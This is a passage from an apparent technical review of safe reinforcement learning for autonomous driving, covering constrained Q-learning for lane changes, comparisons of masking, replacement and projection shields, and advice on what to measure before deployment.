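Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues (2018), in *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing*, trained a DQN to change lanes so that a car stayed close to its desired speed. Formal verification ensured that the car executed only safe actions. The agent learned the task without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based driver. The agent's input consisted of only 13 numbers, which helped it learn fast.

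An input of fixed length has room for only a fixed number of vehicles. If it covers the six nearest cars, the agent cannot see the seventh, even if that is the slow lorry that makes a lane a bad choice. Huegle and colleagues removed this limit in 2019 with a network called DeepSet-Q. For each vehicle within 80 metres, ahead or behind, the input has three numbers: its relative distance, speed and lane. A small network $\phi$ processes each vehicle's numbers $x_j$ separately. The program adds up the results, and a second network $\rho$ turns the sum into a summary of the traffic:

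$$\Psi = \rho\left(\sum_j \phi(x_j)\right)$$

The last layers combine this summary with the agent's speed and whether there is a lane on either side, then output the three Q-values. A sum can have any number of terms, and their order makes no difference.

With 30 vehicles on the road, DeepSet-Q averaged 215.5 over ten training runs. A convolutional network that read a bird's-eye grid scored 203.2, and a network with slots for 20 cars scored 201.6. With 90 vehicles the scores were much closer, because dense traffic leaves little room to manoeuvre. DeepSet-Q had a bigger advantage when the training data contained at most six surrounding vehicles. In the 30-vehicle test, this restriction lowered its score by less than 1 per cent and the convolutional network's by about 12 per cent.

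DeepSet-Q used the ordinary learning target and checked safety only after the agent chose an action. If the chosen lane change was unsafe, the car kept its lane. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019), which builds on DeepSet-Q, also used the ordinary learning target.

### Three rules and their order of priority

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) moved the rules into the learning target in *Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, the first version of *Deep Constrained Q-learning*. Their agent uses the DeepSet-Q network and the usual three actions, and its reward depends only on speed. Huegle and colleagues had also subtracted 0.01 from the reward for each lane change, but Kalweit and colleagues dropped this deduction and used a constraint for comfort instead.

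| Rule | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Safety | A lane change that predicted traffic makes unsafe, or that leaves the road |
| Keep right | Anything but "right" if the gaps ahead in the car's own lane and the lane to its right both exceed 10 seconds; "left" if the gaps ahead in its own lane and the lane to its left both do |
| Comfort | An action that leads to an expected total of more than two lane changes over five decisions (10 seconds) |

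The safety test predicts traffic with a constant-velocity planner based on a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front. Kalweit and colleagues also tried basing the comfort rule on speed gained, which led to equivalent behaviour.

When the safety and keep-right rules conflict, safety has priority and the car stays in its lane. The keep-right and comfort rules can also conflict, but Kalweit and colleagues don't say which of them has priority. Suppose the keep-right rule allows only "right", and the agent expects to change lanes twice more within the ten seconds to pass a lorry further on. Going right would make three lane changes, so the comfort rule rejects it.

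A designer can settle every such conflict in advance by ranking the rules.

1. Start with the actions that pass the safety rule.
2. Apply the next most important rule. If at least one action remains, continue with the smaller set. If none does, ignore the rule for this decision.
3. Do the same with each remaining rule.

In the example, the car moves right if keep-right ranks second and stays in its lane if comfort ranks second. As with dead ends, the learning target must use the same ranking as the driving program.

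Conflicts between safety and the keep-right rule also make the violation count harder to interpret. A car that stays in its lane because another is alongside has broken the rule as written. A count of zero in busy traffic therefore means either that no such conflict arose or that the count excludes steps on which the car could not safely move right.

### Training and competing methods

Kalweit and colleagues trained every method for 2.5 million updates on the same 500,000 transitions, or about 278 hours of driving. The random driver that collected them had to obey only the safety rule, so the batch contains many violations of the other two rules. They considered training such a network online infeasible because it requires executing so many actions. They changed the SUMO simulator's settings so that the other drivers kept right. They trained each agent ten times and tested it with 20 to 80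 vehicles on the road.

They compared CDQN with three other methods. The first was safe policy extraction, with all three rules in the filter.

The second was reward shaping, with penalties for lane changes and for driving outside the right-hand lane:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} - \lambda_{\text{LC}}\,p_{\text{LC}} - \lambda_{\text{KR}}\,p_{\text{KR}}$$

Here $p_{\text{LC}}$ is 1 for a lane change and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{KR}}$ is the lane number, counted from 0 on the right. These penalties apply even to behaviour that the rules allow. The keep-right rule lets a car use the middle lane to overtake a lorry, but the car still receives a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{KR}}$ at every decision. With a weight of 0.1 and a desired speed of 24 metres per second, this equals the penalty for driving 2.4 metres per second too slowly. The lane-change penalty also applies to the two changes that the comfort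 rule allows. Some of the trouble with reward shaping may therefore come from these particular penalties.

The third method left the reward alone and added a penalty to the training loss. For each recorded action that broke a rule, the loss gained a term $\lambda\,Q(s,a)^2$. If the learning target is $y$, the penalised loss for that transition is $(y-q)^2 + \lambda q^2$, which is smallest at

$$q = \frac{y}{1+\lambda}$$

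With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty lowers a forbidden action's value from 8 to 4, so the agent is less likely to choose it. This works only because the returns in this task are positive. If the action's value were −8, the penalty would raise it to −4 and make the agent more likely to choose the action.

Kalweit and colleagues call this third method Lagrangian. Lagrangian algorithms normally adjust the penalty weights during training, but in this study a random search picked fixed weights beforehand. We can therefore learn little from the study about algorithms that do adjust them.

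Kalweit and colleagues tried 50 settings for each penalty method, training each setting for 1.25 million updates. Penalties in the loss led to the same trade-off between speed and violations as penalties in the reward. For the final comparison, they chose the setting with the fewest violations among those whose agent still changed lanes. This criterion favours slow, cautious driving, and a different one would have produced faster baselines with more violations.

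All the agents, including both kinds of penalised agent, drove with the safety check switched on, so the violations in the results concern only comfort and keeping right.

### Why the filtered agent never changed lanes

CDQN was the only agent that satisfied all the constraints at every step. It drove fast, made the most use of the lane changes it was allowed, and varied least between training runs. Every other agent either stayed well below the desired speed or broke many rules, and the penalised agents also varied a lot between runs. Safe policy extraction did worst, with the car staying in its starting lane in all ten training runs.

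Kalweit and colleagues do not explain this last result. It is more extreme than their counterexample would suggest, since the filtered agent there takes a worse route but still moves. The comfort rule is a likely cause because its test depends on what the agent expects to do later.

The agent under safe policy extraction learns as if lane changes were free. When two lanes are about equally fast, their Q-values are nearly equal and small errors decide between them, so the unfiltered policy may weave back and forth. Suppose it would change lanes on 40 per cent of its decisions. The comfort value of changing lanes now is the change itself plus the expected changes over the next four decisions:

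$$1 + 4 \times 0.4 = 2.6$$

This exceeds the limit of 2, so the filter rejects the change. Keeping the lane has a value of $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ and passes. At the next decision the sums are the same, and the car keeps its lane again. The filter rejects each lane change because of later ones that it would also reject. Under these assumptions, any policy that would change lanes on more than a quarter of its decisions gets stuck. (Above a half, keeping the lane fails the test too, but the car has nothing else to fall back on.)

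The keep-right rule partly supports this explanation. When a car starts in the middle or left-hand lane of a quiet road, "right" should sometimes be the only action the rule permits. The Q-values then have no influence, so even badly wrong ones could not keep the car in its lane. Some other rule must have blocked the move, and when no other car is alongside, only the comfort rule can do so.

This explanation assumes that the comfort values described the unfiltered policy. If Kalweit and colleagues trained them on the filtered policy, there must be another cause. CDQN avoids the problem because its comfort values describe a policy that already obeys the rules.

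The result is weak evidence against filtering in general. Mirchevska and colleagues and Huegle and colleagues also trained agents with a safety check outside the network, and those agents changed lanes well. Their check depended on the traffic and not on the agent's own future choices. A fairer comparison would replace the predicted comfort value with an exact count of the last four decisions. Both agents would then face the same rule, and any remaining difference would come from the Q-values.

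### Training on recorded German traffic

Kalweit and colleagues also trained CDQN on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They give its length as 147 hours, but Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), who made the recordings, report 16.5 hours from six locations in *The highD Dataset*, with 110,000 vehicles and 45,000 kilometres driven. The larger figure can't be the vehicles' combined driving time either, since covering 45,000 kilometres in 147 hours would require averaging 306 kilometres per hour.

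The program extracted a clip from five seconds before each lane change to five seconds after it, and divided the clip into two-second steps. Each clip contains one lane change and five time steps, which give four transitions. About 5,000 lane changes gave about 20,000 transitions, 4 per cent of the number in the simulated batch.

A quarter of the decisions in this batch are therefore lane changes. They are far rarer on the road, where Krajewski and colleagues counted 5,600 complete lane changes, or one for every 20 vehicles. Q-learning does not copy how often the drivers chose each action, so the imbalance harms it less than it would harm an algorithm that imitates them. But the batch has no long stretches in which a driver stayed in one lane, so the network has to extrapolate to them.

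The researchers tested the resulting agent only in SUMO, without a real car or further recordings. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it performed as well as the agent trained in simulation. The difference between the two was larger with 50 or more vehicles. It also beat the simulation-trained agent that used safe policy extraction, though that agent never changed lanes and was easy to beat.

The density of the recorded traffic may explain the gap. According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), each recording covers a little over 400 metres of motorway, shows just over 20 vehicles at a time across both directions, and contains mainly fast traffic. That comes to about 25 vehicles per kilometre in each direction. The simulated road is one kilometre long, so 20 to 40 vehicles match the recordings fairly well, while 50 to 80 are two to three times as dense. The smaller batch could also explain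 the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The test shows that human driving data can replace the random driver, at least in light traffic. This is useful because letting a car change lanes at random on a public motorway for 278 hours would be too dangerous.

### Inferring the reward from a demonstrator

The HighD agent learned from human decisions, but the researchers wrote its reward function themselves. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, by the same four researchers, also infers the reward. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible.

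The method assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, according to the softmax of their Q-values. The ratio between two action probabilities then gives the difference between their Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

A Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, here written $F$. Subtracting the future part leaves the difference between the rewards:

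$$r(s,a) - r(s,b) = \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} - \big(F(s,a) - F(s,b)\big)$$

Suppose a driver behind a lorry moves left 60 per cent of the time and keeps the lane 30 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is 0.69. If the future after "left" has a value of 3.0 and the future after "keep lane" has a value of 2.8, then the immediate reward for "left" must be 0.49 higher than for "keep lane". The equations determine only such differences, so the solver has to set the overall reward level in each state.

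If the task has an end, the program starts there and works backwards through the states once. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation until the values converge. Older maximum-entropy methods have to solve the whole decision problem again each time they adjust the reward. In a 32×32 grid world, the new method took under two minutes with a known model and 21 minutes without one, while a standard maximum-entropy method took eight hours and was less accurate.

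For driving, neural networks perform each part of the computation. One predicts how likely the demonstrator is to choose each action, a second estimates the future values $F$ from recorded transitions, and others learn the reward and the Q-values. The program then uses the constrained update to train a further Q-function on the reward inferred from the demonstrations. The designer supplies the constraints, which apply only in this last step, so the demonstrator need not have followed them.

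In the driving experiment, the demonstrator was a DeepSet-Q agent trained without a keep-right rule, as on an American highway. The new agent had to drive on German roads, where a keep-right rule applied to gaps of at least 20 seconds. It learned from 50,000 of the demonstrator's transitions in 100,000 updates. Over five training runs, each tested in 260 scenarios with 30 to 90 vehicles, the new agent never broke a constraint and was only slightly slower than the demonstrator. It still performed well when trained on 1,000 transitions, or about half an hour of driving.

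That half hour does not include the demonstrator's training. The demonstrator was a DQN agent, which normally takes its top-ranked action every time, whereas the method assumes choices that vary with the Q-values. The method evidently works despite this mismatch, but the experiment didn't include human demonstrators, who make mistakes and want different things.

The researchers also trained CDQN with the true reward, on the same 50,000 transitions and for the same 100,000 updates, and it did much worse than the agent with the inferred reward. In its own study, CDQN had 25 times as many updates and ten times as much data, which came from a driver who tried everything. The inferred reward already contains information about the long-term consequences that the demonstrator took into account, so an agent can learn from it with less data. This comparison suggests that CDQN's constrained target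 doesn't make up for a small, narrow batch.

### Lane-changing agents since 2020

In *Q-learning with Long-term Action-space Shaping to Model Complex Behavior*, Kalweit, Hügle and colleagues (2021) from the same group again applied Q-learning to autonomous lane changes. Other researchers have more often adopted the safety filter than the constrained target. *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a DQN whose low-level controller predicts the paths of the car and its neighbours. If the predicted paths come too close, the controller rejects the lane change and the car continues as before. Its predictions rely on the neighbours keeping their speed and lane, which is a weak basis for the "absolute security" the paper claims.

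*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) describes a shield for merging onto a busy motorway. The shield replaces the agent's action when a collision is expected, when the merge would fail because another vehicle occupies the gap, or when the move is unnecessary. An unnecessary move would be steering right again after the car has already merged, in which case the shield makes the car hold its course, so here too "unsafe" includes behaviour that is merely undesirable.

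Masks based on traffic rules have developed separately. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a mask that forbids overtaking on the right and cutting in front of faster traffic. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a rule apply to a degree. The mask restricts only the choice of lane and leaves continuous control of speed to the agent. In simulated motorway merges, the agent learned faster with the mask. In another system, a PPO agent chooses among lane changes that keep clear of the predicted positions of other vehicles. If no lane change does so, adaptive cruise control takes over.

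*DRNet* (2023) discusses Mirchevska and colleagues among the studies that established deep reinforcement learning for lane changes, and *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites them. But no one seems to have independently repeated the comparison between CDQN, safe policy extraction and the two penalty methods, so no result confirms or contradicts it. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* reports that, as of 2025, its authors knew of no study that had used a realistic driving simulator to compare masks that respond to the current state.

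## Choosing between the arrangements: what comparative experiments show

A designer has to decide where to place the pruning and when to switch it on. Krasowski and colleagues compared placements, with every safety mechanism on from the first training step, while Brorholt and colleagues compared when to switch the pruning on. Few other experiments compare arrangements, since most studies of shielding only compare an agent with a shield to one without.

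### Masking, replacement and projection on the same tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared pruning before and after the agent chooses, on the same pendulum and quadrotor tasks they had used to test the training records. Before training, they computed a robust control invariant set for each task. From every state in this set, at least one action keeps the system inside it under any disturbance within the assumed limits. An action passes the safety test if every state it could lead to at the next step is in the set. All the methods used the same set, so none had a better safety test.

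Krasowski and colleagues trained each combination of method and algorithm ten times, for 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. Every agent with a safety mechanism stayed safe. The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor, where replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than masking or projection. The researchers call replacement the best-performing approach for these tasks.

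That average covers five algorithms, three of which choose actions from a continuous range. No method for masking continuous actions existed, so Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one, which fits a box inside the safe actions and rescales the agent's choice to the box. The box must have the same centre as the full range. If accelerations from −5 to 5 are possible but only those from −1 to 5 are safe, the largest such box runs from −1 to 1, and the agent loses most of its safe options. A poor result for this kind of masking is therefore not a reason to avoid masking when the agent chooses from a short list, such as three lane changes.

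The appendix gives the results for each algorithm separately. These are the quadrotor results for PPO with a finite list of actions. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random safe substitute, with penalty | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Random safe substitute, no penalty | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
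| Fail-safe controller, with penalty | −0.19 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Projection, with penalty | −0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Masking | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 (a different measure) |
| Projection, no penalty | −0.34 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Fail-safe controller, no penalty | −0.34 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Random safe substitute, executed action recorded | −0.42 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Projection, executed action recorded | −0.44 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
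| No safety mechanism | −0.11 | 0.03 | – |

Replacement takes the best place among the safe methods and also the second worst, with masking in between. The substitute and the training record therefore mattered more than whether the pruning came before or after the choice. (The fail-safe controller could also use actions that were not on the agent's list, so its rows are not a pure test of the substitute.)

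With DQN, masking averaged −0.15, while every version of replacement averaged between −0.05 and −0.07. The masked agents' standard deviation was 0.16, which suggests that a few did very badly and the rest did about as well as the agents using replacement. Replacement with a random substitute therefore beat masking for both discrete algorithms, so its lead doesn't come only from the continuous ones.

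The evidence is still limited. For PPO, masking trails the unpenalised random substitute by 0.12, a gap that chance could produce. Episodes flown by the same trained agent resemble each other, and with ten independent agents per method, the gap is less than two standard errors. It would be about three if the 30 test episodes behind each figure were independent.

Exploration may explain some of the difference. The DQN agents began by taking a random action on 13.7 per cent of steps, falling to 0.4 per cent within the first 10,000 steps. From then on, a masked agent took its top-ranked safe action almost every time, while an agent with random substitutes still tried a random safe action whenever its top-ranked action was unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by letting the masked agent explore for longer.

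The results without a safety mechanism also differ by algorithm. Discrete PPO did as well without one as with the best safe method, and its unprotected agents violated the limits during training but not in the test episodes. The three continuous algorithms failed without protection, with rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 and violation rates of about 0.95. Most of the reward that safety mechanisms appear to add in the overall average therefore comes from continuous control.

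Krasowski and colleagues' advice is milder than their headline result. They say that masking is particularly easy to implement for discrete actions and performs well there. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation, because small numerical errors often left the optimisation problem without a solution. They also want comparisons on more complex tasks before anyone makes stronger claims.

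### Why the intervention rates do not compare

For replacement and projection, the intervention rate is the share of steps on which the mechanism changed the agent's action. A masked agent never proposes an unsafe action, so there is nothing to count. Krasowski and colleagues instead compare the average size of the safe action set during an episode with its size at the hovering point:

$$\frac{V_{\text{episode}}}{V_{\text{equilibrium}}}$$

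As printed, this ratio would be 1 for an agent that hovers perfectly. But the figures reported for the best masked agents are close to 0, so they are probably 1 minus the ratio, which is the share of the safe action set that has been lost.

Suppose the lane-changing car always has two safe actions out of three, and the reference situation allows all three. The masking measure depends on which situations the agent reaches, so here it is 1 minus 2/3, or about 0.33. The replacement rate also depends on which actions the agent proposes in those situations, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the car always proposes to keep its lane when that is safe, and 1 if it always proposes the unsafe action.

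The 0.28 for masking and the 0.02 for replacement are based on different counts, so they do not show that masking interfered fourteen times as often. Krasowski and colleagues' claim that replacement relies much less on the safety mechanism is sound when replacement is compared with projection, which uses the same count, but not when it is compared with masking.

### Training with the shield or adding it afterwards

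Brorholt and colleagues trained some agents with the shield on and added it to others only afterwards. A third group never had a shield. There were five tasks:

- in a random walk, reach a finishing line before time runs out, using steps that are either fast and expensive or slow and cheap;
- keep a bouncing ball in play with as few hits as possible;
- follow another car as closely as possible without crashing, while either car may accelerate, brake or hold its speed;
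- convert 10 volts to 15, within half a volt, with little switching;
- keep the oil in a tank between two limits and as low as possible, with a pump that must stay off for two seconds once it stops.

Agents trained without the shield received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation. Brorholt and colleagues repeated each training ten times and tested each resulting agent on 1,000 runs. Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules. Agents that trained with the shield did better than those that were given it only after training.

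For cruise control, Brorholt and colleagues trained the agents that had no shield during training for 12,000 episodes, with a penalty of 10. They tried four ways of choosing an action when the shield intervened and several safe actions remained, and allowed 4,000 further episodes for optimising the choice.

| Agent | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Shield added later, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
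| Shield added later, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Shield added later, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Shield added later, agent's highest Q-value | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Trained with the shield | 6,912 | – |

The agent trained with the shield had a cost 36 per cent lower than the best of the other agents. Optimising the substitute actions made little difference and could increase the number of interventions.

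The agent that took the safe action with its highest Q-value was using safe policy extraction. Its cost was 66 per cent higher than that of the agent trained with the shield, and slightly higher than with random substitutes. (The paper prints the change from random substitutes as −1.1 per cent, but the change calculated from the costs is +1.1 per cent.) Masking the same Q-values after training would have produced the same actions, so applying the shield before the agent chose could not have lowered the cost.

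Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without the shield may learn a strategy that contradicts it. In cruise control, an agent with a mild penalty could learn that following very closely earns more reward. If the shield then forces it to brake, it ends up at a distance and speed its strategy was not meant for, and it closes the gap again. An agent trained with the shield learns how close it can stay without being forced back. It also spends no training time in states that the shield will keep it out of. On the bouncing ball task, it learned a simpler strategy and converged faster.

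The CDQN experiments also favoured building the constraints into training, although the comfort rule may have handicapped the filtered agent. For continuous actions, Krasowski (2024) reports in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that a quadrotor benefited from having action projection on during training as well. The evidence therefore supports training with the safety mechanism more strongly than it supports any ranking of where to place it.

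### Smaller comparisons

Krasowski and colleagues found only one application study that compared masking with another provably safe method. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) trained agents for adaptive cruise control, and the masked agent converged slightly faster than the one with projection. In Wang's (2022) motion planning study, a masked agent reached its goal less often than one with projection. This may be because the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, while the other had a continuous range. Neither study tested replacement.

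In the energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues, a fail-safe substitute beat random ones, and both performed better at the start of training than no protection. In the quadrotor benchmark, which substitute was better depended on the algorithm. Without a penalty, random substitutes were better for discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC, while the fail-safe controller was better for continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39). A designer therefore cannot assume that either will be better on a new task.

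No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare masking and replacement directly for discrete actions. Recent studies usually compare one arrangement with no shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains PPO agents behind a mask in two small grid worlds, one with a slippery path past lava and one with a pursuer, and compares them with unmasked agents over five runs each. The demonstrations by Koenighofer and colleagues also use only masks. In one, a delivery drone has to avoid a second drone, which is modeled in the shield as trying to hit it. The masked agent never collided and learned much faster, though the unmasked agent eventually reached a similar reward.

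*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) masks unsafe actions both when the agent chooses and in the Q-learning target, so that they cannot inflate earlier Q-values. To make the controls smoother, the agent also favors safe actions close to its previous one, but the learning target does not include this preference. The Q-values therefore describe a less constrained policy than the one the agent follows, a mild form of the mismatch in safe policy extraction.

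### A decision procedure

With a working safety test and a finite list of actions, a designer can settle most of the choice with five questions.

1. **Is the policy already trained?** If it is and retraining is impossible, add a filter that executes the highest-ranked safe action. The filter can come before or after the choice. Then measure how often the filter intervenes. If it does so often and retraining is possible, train again with the safety test on. The counterexample to safe policy extraction and the five tasks of Brorholt and colleagues make this the best-supported advice on the list.

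2. **Is the training data logged?** If so, no agent acts during training, and masking and replacement differ only once the agent is deployed. Use constrained Q-learning, run the test on every recorded next state, and store the results with the transitions. Convergence is proven for tables of Q-values. For neural networks, the evidence comes mainly from one research group's traffic simulations.

3. **Can the system test every action in time?** The time limit is the interval between decisions, and the relevant figure is the slowest test, not the average. If a full mask takes too long, let the agent rank its actions, test from the top, and switch to a verified fallback when time runs out. The argument for this is a count of the tests, and no experiment is needed to support it. How well the agent then learns is an open question.

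4. **Can the learner see what the mask depends on?** A mask that depends only on the observed state is no problem. If it depends on something hidden, such as a timer, add that to the agent's observations. If the inputs cannot be changed, the shield still protects the system, but learning may suffer under either arrangement. The convergence theorems support this advice, but none of the comparisons measures how much reward a hidden mask costs.

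5. **Is a fallback action known?** If there is one, engineers should verify it in advance and reserve it for dead ends and missed deadlines. If there isn't, the safety test has to guarantee that every permitted action leads to a state with another safe action. Otherwise the agent can only take the least risky action when it runs out of options. The need for a fallback follows from logic, but the evidence on using it as the regular substitute is contradictory.

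If the agent will learn by acting, every action can be tested in time, and the learner sees everything that matters, masking is the simpler starting point. The designer doesn't have to choose a substitute action, tune a penalty or decide which action to record. However, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones and applying a constant penalty did better in the quadrotor benchmark. Both methods need the same safe action set, so the program can switch between them with little extra code. A designer will learn more about the task at hand by training several agents each way in simulation than from the published averages.

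Replacement is the practical choice when the learning algorithm has no masked version. In that case, Koenighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action the shield executed. This suits off-policy algorithms such as DQN, but for discrete PPO on the quadrotor it lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42.

### What to measure before deployment

Violations are the first thing to compare, and measuring them takes many more test runs than measuring reward. If an agent completes 30 episodes without a violation, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent per episode at 95 per cent confidence. The results also depend on which agent is used in the test. Brorholt and colleagues checked their shields with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent may avoid danger by itself and so rarely test the shield. They ran it for a million episodes on the bouncing ball. A shield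 they had built from too few simulated points allowed an unsafe run, but the same design with more points did not.

If a shield limits risk instead of excluding it, the risk has to be counted over whole episodes. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the probability of failure within four steps must stay below 0.1, and the agent can take one risky action without exceeding that limit. Their shield permits an action if the agent could still meet the limit by acting carefully afterwards. It therefore permits the risky action at every step, and an agent that takes it each time exceeds the limit even though the shield permitted every action.

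The intervention rate, or how often the agent's chosen action is replaced, is worth logging only for replacement. Checking what a masked agent would have chosen without the mask does not give an equivalent measure, because the agent never learned the values of the masked actions. Logging the number of safe actions at every step for both arrangements allows them to be compared.

That log also gives the size of the safe action set, which should be reported as a distribution. An average of two safe actions could mean that the car always has two, or that it has three half the time and one the other half. When only one is left, the safety test determines the action. A shrinking set can also be an early warning. In the quadrotor benchmark, projection often moved the system to the edge of the safe region, which left fewer safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave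 almost none.

If the set of allowed actions is often small, the safety test may be too strict. Koenighofer and colleagues flew a simulated drone through wind with shields that allowed a 0, 3 or 5 per cent risk of a crash within 20 steps. With no risk allowed, the drone took a long detour around the buildings. It learned faster and received more reward with either of the more lenient shields than with the strictest shield or no shield. Designers should decide separately whether the extra risk is acceptable, rather than tuning it for reward.

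Experiments should record each dead end separately, including the state, the action that led there and what the fallback did. In a single average, a car that had to ignore a keep-right rule looks the same as one that could no longer avoid a collision.

Reward should be measured with the shield on, since that is how the system will run. If it falls far below what the Q-values predict, the agent may have learned a plan that depends on actions the shield keeps blocking. Reward should also be measured over several training runs. The standard deviations in the quadrotor table are often as large as the differences between methods, so one good agent is weak evidence for its training method.

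The last test is to switch the shield off, in simulation only, and count the unsafe actions and their consequences. This indicates roughly what would happen if the shield failed in operation. Agents trained behind a mask may do badly in this test, as they did in μRTS and Craftax. A low intervention rate is no substitute, because the shield has kept the agent close to safe states and the agent may never have had to recover from a mistake.
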